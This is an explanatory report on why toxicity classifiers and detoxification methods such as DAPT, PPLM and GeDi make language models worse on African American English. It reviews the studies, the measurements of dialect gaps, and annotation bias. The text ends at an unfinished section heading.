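# How Toxicity Mitigation Degrades Language Models on African American English, and How to Measure It

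## African American English, toxicity mitigation and the utility gap

Toxicity mitigation, or detoxification, is any change to a language model's data, training or decoding (the step that turns its probabilities into words) meant to reduce rude, hateful or abusive output. It can also make the model worse at reading and continuing harmless text, and the loss can be larger for African American English (AAE) than for Standard American English (SAE), the variety taught in US schools. In 2021, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*) and Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*) showed this and traced the damage to toxicity classifiers and the labels used to train them. These classifiers score how likely people are to judge a text toxic, and they often give high scores to harmless AAE.

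### The variety and its names

Many but not all Black Americans speak AAE, as do some people who are not Black. The *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS, an atlas of pidgin and creole languages, describes it as a native variety for some African Americans and a second variety for others. The chapter also describes a shared core with regional differences. For instance, the speech of southwest Louisiana has some patterns in common with Louisiana Creole. AAE has its own grammar, which outsiders who imitate it often get wrong.

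Four features come up again and again in the research on language models:

| Feature | AAE example | SAE equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | Sue be singing. | Sue usually sings. |
| Absent copula | He nice. | He is nice. |
| Negative concord | I ain't never had no money. | I have never had any money. |
| Phonetic spelling | disrespectin | disrespecting |

Habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly. "He be working" means he usually works, and it can imply that he is not at work right now. A reader who takes it for an incorrect "he is working" therefore misunderstands both the grammar and the meaning. Leaving out the copula, the linking verb "to be", also follows a rule. According to ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a guide from the University of Oregon, speakers can leave out "is" and "are" but not "am", so "I coming over" is not possible AAE.

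The other two features are less distinctive. Many vernacular dialects of English have negative concord, in which several negative words express a single negation, and speakers of nearly every variety sometimes say "-in" for "-ing". Phonetic spelling is a writing habit rather than a grammatical feature, but it matters here because so much of the test material comes from Twitter.

Real AAE also uses these features less often than one might expect. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever had a linguist mark five grammatical features in 100 five-turn excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers. Thirty-seven excerpts contained none of them. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), Dunlap and McCoy detected habitual "be" in about 44 of every 10,000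 sentences in a large set of tweets. A test text with a dialect marker in every clause is probably closer to caricature than to how people write.

Studies use different names for African American English (AAE), partly because they mean different things by them. When the linguist William Labov wrote about "Black English Vernacular" in 1972, he mainly meant the speech of Black youth aged 8 to 19 who took full part in inner-city street culture, according to ORAAL. "African American Vernacular English" (AAVE) is still common in computer science. In Language Jones' *What's in a name?* (2020), the linguist Taylor Jones objects to the word "vernacular", which means roughly "casual", because AAE also has a formal register, as in a speech by Martin Luther King Jr. Many linguists now prefer "African American Language" (AAL), which doesn't imply that the variety began as either a dialect of English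 or a creole. "Ebonics" fell out of use among linguists after a 1996 controversy over schools in Oakland turned it into an insult.

The comparison variety has just as many labels. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) uses "White Mainstream English" to point out that people treat white Americans' usage as neutral, and Xu and colleagues use "White-Aligned English". From here on, this report uses AAE and SAE, whatever terms a given study uses.

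### What counts as toxic

Most of this research takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw that gives comments a score between 0 and 1. The service's page *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) survey 241 papers that use or study the service, which they call the de facto standard. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

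A comment has to meet both conditions of the public definition to count as toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions for the people who labeled the training data required only one. If someone swears cheerfully at an old friend in a tweet, nobody is going to leave the conversation, so the tweet is not toxic under the public definition. An annotator who finds swearing rude could still label it toxic, and the classifier learns from that label.

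Welbl and colleagues adopt the Perspective definition with two reservations. Judgments of toxicity depend on the rater's background and the context the rater imagines. The definition also covers only one kind of harm, so a model that repeats stereotypes in polite language can pass a toxicity test.

There are still good reasons to mitigate toxicity. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, some of it abusive, and the models reproduce the abuse even when nobody asks for it. When Welbl and colleagues had their unmitigated model continue harmless openings 25 times each, 44% of the openings led to at least one continuation that scored as toxic. Much online abuse targets minority groups, so AAE speakers have as much to gain from mitigation as anyone. Xu and colleagues describe the goal as reducing toxic output without hurting the model on nontoxic text. "Utility" means how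 well a model reads, continues or acts on such harmless text.

### Loss and perplexity

The most common way to put a number on utility starts from how language models work. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To measure the model on an existing text, researchers look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, take the natural logarithm, flip the sign and average over all N tokens. The result is the loss, in units called nats:

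loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^loss. Lower is better for both.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose each word is one token and a model gives the tokens of "He usually works" probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 3.00 and 1.61, so the loss, which is their average, is 2.30 and the perplexity is 10. The model is roughly as uncertain as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens each time. If it gives the tokens of "He be working" probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.05, the loss is 3.30 and the perplexity is about 27.

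The two losses differ by 1.0, and the second perplexity is 2.7 times the first. A difference in loss always corresponds to a ratio in perplexity, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. This matters when comparing the two 2021 papers, since Xu and colleagues report perplexities and Welbl and colleagues report losses.

### The dialect gap and the added gap

The dialect gap is how much worse a model does on AAE than on SAE. With loss as the measure:

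dialect gap = loss on AAE − loss on SAE

For a measure where higher is better, such as accuracy, the subtraction goes the other way round, so that a positive gap always means worse on AAE. The added gap is the part that appears with mitigation:

added gap = dialect gap after mitigation − dialect gap before mitigation

It takes four measurements to compute. In this invented example, mitigation raises the loss on both dialects, but by more on AAE:

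| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on AAE | 4.0 | 4.6 | +0.6 |
| Loss on SAE | 3.5 | 3.7 | +0.2 |
| Dialect gap | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |

Subtracting the two gaps (0.9 − 0.5) or the two changes (0.6 − 0.2) gives an added gap of 0.4.

A model's dialect gap after mitigation does not show how large its added gap is. For example, a model might have a loss of 5.0 on AAE and 4.0 on SAE before mitigation, and 5.2 and 4.2 afterwards. Its dialect gap is 1.0 nat, which is bad for AAE speakers, but mitigation raised the loss equally on both dialects, so the added gap is zero. Replacing the toxicity classifier would probably not narrow this model's gap. Another model might start out better on AAE, with a loss of 3.5 against 3.8 on SAE, and end up at 4.0 on both. Testing only the finished model would show no dialect gap, but mitigation raised the loss by 0.5 on AAE and only 0.2 on SAE,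 so the added gap is 0.3.

Welbl and colleagues found something like that second case when they compared topics instead of dialects. Before mitigation, their model had a lower loss on Wikipedia sentences about Hispanic Americans (3.46) than on sentences about European Americans (3.68). After they filtered the training data for toxicity, loss rose more on the sentences about Hispanic Americans than on those about any other ethnic group they tested.

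Language models usually perform worse on African American English (AAE) even before toxicity mitigation. The unmitigated model had a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on white-aligned tweets, a gap of 0.76. The researchers attributed this gap to the scarcity of AAE in the training corpus, where it makes up about 0.07% of documents. Because the gap already existed, they measured how much the loss on each dialect rose from its own baseline instead of comparing the mitigated models directly. The corpus had already been through a keyword filter for insults and slurs, so the increase in the gap reflects only the filtering they added.

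Much of the recent evidence covers only the dialect gap. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) evaluates six openly available models. One of them, Microsoft's Phi-4, had a perplexity of 123.9 on AAE continuations and 26.7 on SAE ones, a large gap of about 1.5 nats. But the study doesn't include versions of these models from before toxicity mitigation, so it can't measure how much of the gap, if any, mitigation caused.

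### Understanding, production and prejudice

A language model can fail AAE speakers in three ways that people often conflate. It can fail to understand AAE, fail to produce it when someone wants it to, or show prejudice against its speakers by treating them worse because of how they write.

A model that is good at detecting features of African American English (AAE) is not necessarily good at producing them. De Timmerman and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without its reasoning mode, along with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Gemini with reasoning was by far the best at detecting AAE features, with an F1 score of 0.91 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect). But it produced the least AAE of the three when asked to continue the same conversations. Detecting a feature is not the same as understanding the sentence, but a model probably can't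 interpret habitual "be" reliably if it can't detect it.

Production is harder to define, because it is not obvious that people want AAE from a chatbot. De Timmerman and colleagues cite one study in which AAE-speaking evaluators rated chatbots lower the more AAE features the chatbots used, and another in which African American users felt alienated both when a writing tool failed to recognize AAE and when it tried to imitate it. So a model that answers an AAE question in SAE has not necessarily failed. Failure is clearer when a user asks for AAE, or when the model continues or edits text the user wrote in AAE. Dunlap and McCoy tested the first situation by asking three older chat models to write as AAE speakers. The models mostly underused the dialect's grammar and often used it in the wrong places. Meta's Llama 3 used habitual "be" only 14% as often as people do.

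The same experiment also revealed the third kind of harm, prejudice. The life stories that the models made up repeatedly featured absent fathers, gangs and escape from the neighborhood through basketball or the military. Prejudice can also appear without any AAE in the output. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that prejudice against AAE speakers persisted in models even after developers had reduced the models' overt racial bias. The decisions they studied included judgments about employability and criminality. A model could understand every word of an AAE text and still be prejudiced against its writer, so neither loss nor comprehension scores will reveal this harm. It needs its own tests because utility, and therefore the dialect gap, concerns understanding and production.

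The most direct harm to users is having to switch dialects. Xu and colleagues warn that AAE speakers may have to write in SAE to get a system to work for them, which is tiring and demeaning, and that some may stop using it altogether. Giving up on the system hurts people who need it to reach customer service or complete a school assignment. When models fail to produce AAE, users lose their own voice. Given the context "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* favored continuing with "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". A writing assistant with that preference would correct users' AAE without being asked.

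The problem is also harder to see when speakers of African American English switch to SAE. A company that checks its logs will find people writing in SAE and getting good answers, with no record of what they would have written otherwise.

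## Why toxicity classifiers flag harmless African American English

To build a toxicity classifier, researchers collect texts, pay people to label each one as toxic or harmless, and train a model to predict the labels of new texts. The labels on AAE texts often don't match what the writer's own community would find toxic.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95. In AAE, "his ass" can mean "him", and speakers don't take the sentence as an insult.

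### Annotators who misread the dialect

Xu and colleagues call it "annotation bias" when crowdworkers who don't know AAE mistake it for toxic language. Sap and colleagues tested whether these workers would judge tweets differently if they knew more about the author. They showed 1,351 tweets to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. Some workers saw only the tweet. Others also saw its likely dialect or the likely race of its author, both inferred with software that estimates dialect from word choice. Five workers rated each tweet in each condition.

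For AAE tweets, fewer workers answered "yes" when they had this information:

| What workers saw | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both drops in the "anyone" column are statistically significant. In the other column, only the drop for race is.

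Since the tweets were the same in every condition, part of the toxic label must come from what readers assume about the author. It is less clear how much of the drop came from workers understanding the tweets better. The researchers told workers in the instructions that some words are harmless when Black people use them, so some workers may have given the answers the researchers seemed to want. Sap and colleagues also point out that people may adjust their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Some "yes" answers should remain regardless, because the researchers deliberately included tweets from the toxic categories of their source datasets.

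Choosing different annotators does not obviously solve the problem. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier on labels from feminist and antiracist activists. It still classified AAE tweets as sexist about twice as often as SAE tweets. They also note that 48% of the workers who labeled another large dataset were in Venezuela, and that its creators did not consider whether this affected the labels.

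### How AAE ends up among the toxic examples

A classifier can also learn false associations from correctly labeled comments. Much online abuse targets minority groups, so the names of those groups appear more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones. Xu and colleagues call this "sampling bias". An early version of Perspective API gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score because many of the training comments that contained "gay" used it as an insult.

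This version of sampling bias explains errors on identity words better than errors on dialect, since people who attack Black users online presumably don't usually write in AAE. AAE gets into the toxic class mainly because of how researchers search for abuse. Only about 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse, so a random sample would contain very few, and researchers instead search for tweets that contain suspicious words.

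Thomas Davidson and colleagues collected tweets for a 2017 dataset by searching for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate speech vocabulary. Some of those terms are everyday words for many AAE speakers, who used them on Twitter far more often than anyone used the rest of the list. As a result, AAE is overrepresented in the dataset. Annotators labeled 77% of its 24,783 tweets "offensive" and only 17% harmless, so a classifier trained on it is trained on many examples of AAE, most of them labeled as text to flag.

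### Reclaimed words

Some words have different meanings depending on who says them. The n-word ending in "-er" is a racist slur, but Black speakers typically use the "-a" form innocuously, often for a friend or just for a man. Davidson and colleagues found the "-a" form in about 2.25% of AAE tweets and 0.15% of SAE tweets. When Sap and colleagues trained a simple word-counting model on another popular dataset, the "-a" form and its plural were the strongest predictors of the label "hateful", so a model like this would flag many friendly greetings.

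More training data would not fully solve this, because the text often lacks the information needed to settle its meaning. Perspective API scores a short text without information about the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation, as Hartmann and colleagues explain, so the same words get the same score whether they come from a friend or a hostile stranger.

Researchers also disagree about the right label. In 2018, Zeerak Waseem and colleagues argued that annotators should never count the "-a" form as offensive, because it is so common among AAE speakers. Davidson and colleagues agree that a classifier should not penalize AAE speakers for the word, but ask how it should treat the word when a white user says it to a Black user.

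A language model does not belong to any group that could reclaim a slur. Welbl and colleagues therefore consider it unsafe for a model to generate reclaimed slurs, though they accept that this rule is wrong for some applications. The rule seems like a sensible default for what a chatbot writes, but it does not justify treating a user's message as toxic or making a model worse at understanding one.

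### From labels to scores

Sap and colleagues traced the bias from the labels to the classifiers in two datasets: the 2017 Davidson dataset and a set of about 100,000 tweets that Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues published in 2018. They used a dialect classifier by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues to estimate how likely each tweet was to be AAE. Then they calculated the correlation between that estimate and each label, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

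AAE correlated at 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the Davidson dataset and at 0.35 with the "abusive" label in the Founta dataset. Its correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker, at −0.06 in Davidson and 0.14 in Founta. So annotators mostly treated AAE as rude rather than hateful. Without tweets containing the "-a" form of the n-word, the Founta hate speech correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05.

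Next, the researchers trained a classifier on each dataset and measured its false positive rate. For the label "offensive", this is the share of tweets without that label that the classifier calls offensive anyway:

| Training dataset and label | False positive rate, AAE | False positive rate, SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The classifier made the opposite error more often for SAE. Among tweets that annotators had put in one of the Davidson dataset's toxic categories, it labeled 7.9% of the SAE tweets harmless, compared with 1.1% of the AAE tweets.

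Overall accuracy would not have revealed any of this. The Davidson classifier was more accurate on AAE (94.3%) than on SAE (87.5%), because so many AAE tweets in that dataset are labeled "offensive" that a classifier can be accurate on AAE by flagging nearly everything. The false positive rates probably understate the problem too, because they are calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. If an annotator wrongly labeled a harmless AAE tweet offensive and the classifier also flags it, that counts as a correct prediction.

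The bias carried over to tweets outside the training datasets. On a separate collection, the Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for SAE tweets. When Sap and colleagues repeated the test on tweets from survey participants who had reported their race, the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. The smaller gap makes sense because many Black users don't write in AAE or don't do so in every tweet.

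Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern with simpler classifiers and five datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. All five classifiers assigned AAE tweets to at least one abusive category significantly more often than SAE tweets. The only significant difference in the other direction was for racism in one dataset, and that dataset's classifier almost never used the label.

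Perspective API matters most for language models, because developers have used it both to filter training data and to grade the results. Welbl and colleagues ran it on the tweets they later used to test their models:

| Perspective API score | AAE tweets | SAE tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Share above 0.5 | 27.9% | 15.4% |

If a developer removed everything scoring above 0.5, AAE tweets would be 1.8 times as likely to be removed. Hartmann and colleagues point out that nobody outside Jigsaw can say why the gap exists, since the company has not documented who its annotators were. It could come from annotation bias, sampling bias or both. No human had labeled these tweets for toxicity, so the scores alone don't show how many of the flagged ones were harmless.

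### Is it just profanity?

The AAE tweets in these samples may contain more profanity, in which case a classifier could give them higher scores without being biased against the dialect.

Word choice explains part of the gap. Davidson and colleagues repeated their comparison using only tweets that contained the "-a" form of the n-word. Across all tweets, the classifier trained on the Davidson dataset had labeled AAE tweets offensive 2.7 times as often as SAE tweets. Among tweets containing the word, the ratio fell to 1.2. For the "abusive" label in the Founta dataset, it fell from 2.2 to 1.3. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset also labeled SAE tweets containing the word as hate speech more often than AAE ones (64.5% against 57.8%), which is appropriate because the word is worse coming from outsiders. But a gap usually remained when the comparison was limited to tweets containing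 the same word, and sometimes it grew. Among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on the Founta dataset labeled 7.4% of AAE tweets and 2.7% of SAE tweets as hate speech.

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate profanity from grammar directly. They trained classifiers on the Davidson and Founta datasets and ran them on 50,000 AAE tweets. To test profanity, they took about 6,000 tweets with swear words and replaced those words with milder ones, such as "butt" for "ass". To test grammar, they searched the 50,000 tweets for words and phrases typical of AAE grammar and checked whether the classifiers flagged those tweets more often:

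| AAE tweets | "Offensive" (Davidson) | "Abusive" (Founta) |
|---|---|---|
| With swear words, original | 96.2% | 67.8% |
| With swear words replaced | 64.1% | 51.0% |
| All 50,000 tweets | 28.5% | 19.9% |
| With auxiliaries such as "finna" | 28.3% | 20.7% |
| With markers such as habitual "be" | 27.9% | 21.5% |
| With preverbal markers such as "ain't" | 28.7% | 21.7% |

Replacing the swear words made a large difference, while the grammatical features made almost none. In a reproduction, *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Bose, Pandey and Fund confirmed the effect of swear words but found that its size depends heavily on the replacements chosen.

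The grammar result does not rule out a penalty for AAE grammar. All 50,000 tweets are AAE, so Harris and colleagues compared AAE that contains a particular feature with AAE in general. The rates would also be about equal if a classifier penalized the whole dialect. Detecting a grammar penalty would require comparing the same messages in AAE and SAE, which the researchers recommend for future work.

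Even after the swear words were replaced, the classifier trained on the Davidson dataset flagged 64% of the tweets, more than twice the rate for AAE tweets overall. Imperfect editing probably explains some of this, since the method removed all the swear words and kept the meaning in only 78% of 50 tweets checked by hand. Tweets with swearing may also be angrier on average. But it is hard to see how profanity could explain why the classifiers still labeled "Brittany dry butt" as both "offensive" and "abusive".

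Profanity doesn't justify the higher scores, because under Perspective's public definition it isn't toxic everywhere it appears. Harris and colleagues add that very few of their tweets were likely to be real hate speech, since they could only collect tweets that were still online on a moderated platform. Their classifier trained on the Founta dataset still labeled 5.4% of the AAE tweets as hate speech.

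Profanity probably explains much of the gap in scores on tweets, but largely because the classifiers treat common AAE words as toxic regardless of how people use them. These studies did not measure whether AAE tweets are more toxic on average by the standards of the people who write and read them. Sap and colleagues explicitly assume that they are not.

### Attempts to fix the classifiers

Better labels are the most direct remedy. Developers could tell annotators each tweet's likely dialect, as Sap and colleagues did, or hire annotators who speak it. Xu and colleagues warn that better labeling can cost more, which is a serious obstacle for a dataset of 100,000 tweets.

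Keeping the labels and changing how the classifier learns from them takes less work than correcting them. Debiasing methods that do this try to stop a model from relying on shortcuts, such as a single word that happens to predict the toxic label. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues tested common methods in 2021. According to Harris and colleagues, these methods reduced bias against AAE less effectively than correcting the training data did. Xu and colleagues, citing the same work, call the best debiasing methods "still far from perfect".

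One would expect this if many of the labels are wrong. A debiasing method can teach a classifier to ignore "gay" when the training data also contains harmless comments with that word. But if annotators labeled the harmless AAE tweets as toxic, the data contains few correct examples to learn from.

Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) had more success with an ensemble, a system that combines several models. Theirs includes a specialized classifier trained on AAE text. They report that it substantially reduced racial bias on every dataset they tried, with little loss of accuracy. That is encouraging, but accuracy is hard to interpret here, because if annotators wrongly labeled a harmless AAE tweet as toxic, a classifier that gets it right is marked wrong. A small loss could mean that the method did little damage or that it left many of the original mistakes in place. A dataset of AAE with trustworthy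 toxicity labels would settle the question, and Harris and colleagues were still calling for one in 2022.

Removing one kind of bias may leave another. Jigsaw published its finding about "I am a gay man" and ran a public competition on unintended bias. Xu and colleagues took their training labels from that competition, but their detoxified models still got worse on AAE.

### What replaces Perspective API

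Nobody will be able to rerun the measurements in the 2021 papers after Perspective API closes at the end of 2026. Repeating them was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that other researchers used a newer version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of 100,000 text openings for testing language models. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to nontoxic, and only 232 changed the other way. The scores of 0.36 and 0.26 come from the version that Welbl and colleagues used, so they may not hold for later ones. To preserve a reference point, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

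Several tools could replace Perspective, and their definitions of toxicity come from different sources. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it probably shares some of Perspective's errors. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's free moderation service has a fixed list of 13 categories, and the company can change the model behind it without changing its name, much as Jigsaw did.

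Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models that check text against a written policy. This could help with AAE, because a developer could include in the policy the kind of information that Sap and colleagues gave their workers. But Hartmann and colleagues assess only the design of these models, not how they score AAE. It remains unclear whether guard models flag harmless AAE less often than Perspective does.

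The evidence is better for general-purpose language models, which researchers increasingly use instead of human annotators to label text. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Törnberg wrote 20 short messages in SAE and made an AAE version of each by applying nine documented features, such as habitual "be" and negative concord. The models then classified each message as toxic or not, with no information about dialect or race.

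Eighteen of the 19 models called the AAE versions toxic more often. On average, the share of "yes" answers was 9.1 percentage points higher for AAE. All 19 also judged the AAE versions angrier, by an average of 15.3 points. Harris and colleagues lacked this comparison between messages with the same content. It suggests that dialect features can raise a toxicity judgment even when the content does not change.

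The experiment used only 20 messages, all expressing confrontation or frustration, so many may be borderline cases where a small effect of dialect changes the answer. The gap could be smaller for neutral messages, such as ones about dinner plans. Applying the features by rule may also have produced messages that use them more often than people do in actual AAE writing. Törnberg doesn't report how many of the 18 differences in toxicity were statistically significant on their own. He ran the tests between January and March 2026, so they don't cover later models.

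The cause is also uncertain. Törnberg attributes the gaps to the low status of AAE in the text that models learn from. Scarcity could also contribute. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. Neither study tests these explanations by changing the training data.

Switching from one language model to another is unlikely to remove the problem, since the 19 models came from nine organizations and nearly all erred in the same direction. Törnberg also warns that the usual check, comparing a model's labels with a small sample of human labels, is unlikely to catch it. If the human annotators misread AAE in the same way, the model's mistakes will count as agreement.

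## How detoxification methods pass classifier errors to the language model

A biased toxicity classifier harms a language model only when someone uses its scores, or the labels it was trained on, to choose the model's training text or steer its output. Xu and colleagues tested four such methods on GPT-2 medium, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Welbl and colleagues trained their own 1.4-billion-parameter model and also tried removing documents with high toxicity scores before training.

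The four methods that Xu and colleagues tested all depend on the same labels from Civil Comments, a set of online comments. To avoid ambiguous examples, the researchers removed every comment that between 10% and 50% of its annotators had called toxic. This probably made the labels worse for AAE. If two of ten annotators misread a harmless AAE comment as toxic, it is removed from the data, and if six do, it becomes an example of toxicity. It can serve as an example of harmless text only if nearly all its annotators understand it.

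### Further training on nontoxic text (DAPT)

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues training a finished language model on text labeled nontoxic. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to make the next token of that text more probable. Neural networks tend to lose abilities that new training data doesn't exercise, and DAPT relies on this "catastrophic forgetting" to make the model forget toxic language.

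Further training on nontoxic text reduces toxic output fairly well. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents. Before this training, 48% of harmless openings led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. The figure fell to 23% after training on nontoxic documents and rose to 77% after training on toxic ones.

Xu and colleagues argue that DAPT makes the model forget AAE as well as toxicity, because the labels keep so much AAE out of the nontoxic text. Another possible reason is that AAE speakers wrote few of the comments, which better labels would not change. To find out how much the labels matter, a developer could train another copy of the model on a random sample of the same comments, including the toxic ones. If that copy's performance on AAE drops just as much, the labels are not the main problem.

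Training for longer makes the model forget more, whatever the cause. The damage is in the model's parameters, so the developer can't turn it off for a particular user and has to go back to the original model to undo it.

### Steering the hidden states (PPLM)

Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, introduced, leaves the parameters alone and intervenes while the model is writing. A language model turns the text so far into hidden states, long lists of numbers from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. PPLM adds a small toxicity classifier that reads those hidden states. For each new token, it does the following:

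1. The language model processes the text so far, and the classifier estimates from the hidden states how toxic the text is.
2. An algorithm computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the hidden states would raise the probability of "nontoxic" fastest, and moves the hidden states a little way in that direction. It usually repeats this 3 to 10 times.
3. The language model computes new probabilities from the altered hidden states and picks the next token.

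Left unchecked, this soon produces gibberish that happens to satisfy the classifier. PPLM therefore includes two safeguards. While it moves the hidden states, it also penalizes changes that take the new probabilities far from the original ones. Then it blends the two sets of probabilities:

final probability ∝ (steered probability)^γ × (original probability)^(1−γ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Dathathri and colleagues found that a γ between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well, which gives the steered probabilities most of the weight.

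The classifier used for detoxification was trained on comments from an earlier Jigsaw competition. In a test on strings of text that other researchers had designed to provoke racist output from GPT-2, detoxification reduced the share of toxic continuations from 63.6% to 4.6%.

PPLM passes on the classifier's dialect error through the gradient. If the labels associate AAE with toxicity, the direction that lowers the classifier's toxicity score also leads partly away from AAE, so PPLM will push the hidden states that way even when the text is harmless. The safeguards limit how far PPLM can push them but don't correct the direction.

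PPLM may also interfere with the model's understanding of AAE prompts. The hidden states it changes include those for the prompt, so it alters how the model represents the writer's words before the model continues them. Dathathri and colleagues describe the changes as "gradual reinterpretations of the past".

### Reweighting each next token (GeDi)

GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", also acts while the language model generates text, but it changes the next-token probabilities directly. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) trained a second, smaller language model on equal numbers of toxic and nontoxic comments, each preceded by a code for its label. The smaller model can therefore predict the next word as if the text were toxic and as if it were nontoxic. GeDi compares these two predictions, so the original design needs both kinds of data, although Xu and colleagues describe the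 smaller model as trained on nontoxic data.

If a word is much more likely in the nontoxic version than in the toxic one, that is evidence that the text is nontoxic. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, turns this into a nontoxic score between 0 and 1 for the text with each candidate word added. GeDi then applies this rule:

new probability ∝ base probability × (nontoxic score)^ω

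The base probability comes from the main language model. The exponent ω (omega) sets the strength of the detoxification, and at ω = 0 the base probability is unchanged.

Here is an invented example. A language model is continuing a harmless text, and an AAE word has a base probability of 0.30. Its SAE counterpart has a base probability of 0.20, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 in favor of the AAE word. But the smaller model learned from biased labels, and it gives the AAE word a nontoxic score of 0.4 and the SAE word a score of 0.9. The new odds are 1.5 × (0.4/0.9)^ω:

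| ω | Odds of the AAE word against the SAE word |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | about 1.18 |
| 1 | about 0.67 |
| 30 | about 0.00000000004 (4 in 100 billion) |

At ω = 0.3, the model is still more likely to write the AAE word than the SAE word, but at ω = 1 the SAE word is more likely. At ω = 30, the value Krause and colleagues used, the model will almost never write the AAE word.

This also raises perplexity sharply. When a word's probability falls from 0.30 to below 1 in 20 billion, its negative log-probability rises by more than 22 nats. If it is the only affected word in a ten-token sentence, the average loss per token rises by more than 2 nats and the perplexity becomes more than nine times as high. Xu and colleagues found that ω = 30 gave nearly infinite perplexities, so they lowered it to 0.3 for that test. Their perplexity results for GeDi therefore describe a much weaker version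 than its inventors recommended.

Krause and colleagues had not noticed any such degradation. They asked people to rate 100 outputs from each model, and toxicity fell from 1.45 to below 1.2 on a three-point scale, while linguistic quality was at least as high as before. These ratings can be consistent with the degradation because the raters saw only the text the models generated, and a model can generate good sentences while giving almost no probability to the sentences that an AAE speaker would write.

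The nontoxic scores depend on the whole text so far, which makes GeDi more harmful to people who write in AAE. Suppose that choosing an AAE word over its SAE counterpart halves the odds that the text is nontoxic. If the smaller model estimates those odds at 20 to 1 with the SAE word, the scores are 0.95 for the SAE word and 0.91 for the AAE word. At ω = 30, the AAE word becomes about 4 times less likely relative to the SAE word. But if the smaller model has misclassified the user's AAE prompt as toxic, the odds with the SAE word might be only 1 to 2. The scores are then 0.33 and 0.20, and the AAE word becomes more than 4 million times less likely. In practice, GeDi averages the evidence over the length of the text, which reduces the effect of any single word, but the penalty is still larger when the prompt has been misclassified.

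GeDi also has a filter, which the examples above omit. It keeps every word with a nontoxic score above a cutoff, plus enough of the other highest-scoring words to cover at least 20% of the total probability, and deletes the rest. At ω = 30, the filter would reduce the AAE word's probability from nearly zero to exactly zero.

The classifier's quirks can affect the output in unexpected ways. Krause and colleagues' detoxified model sometimes stopped in the middle of a sentence. They think this happened because the smaller model could not assign a high probability that a text was nontoxic until the text had ended, so it often rated the token that ended the text as the safest. They fixed this by raising the probability of nontoxicity that the smaller model starts from. This problem was visible because it affected text in general, but a problem that mainly affects AAE is easier to miss if nobody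 tests on AAE.

### Choosing the least toxic of several outputs

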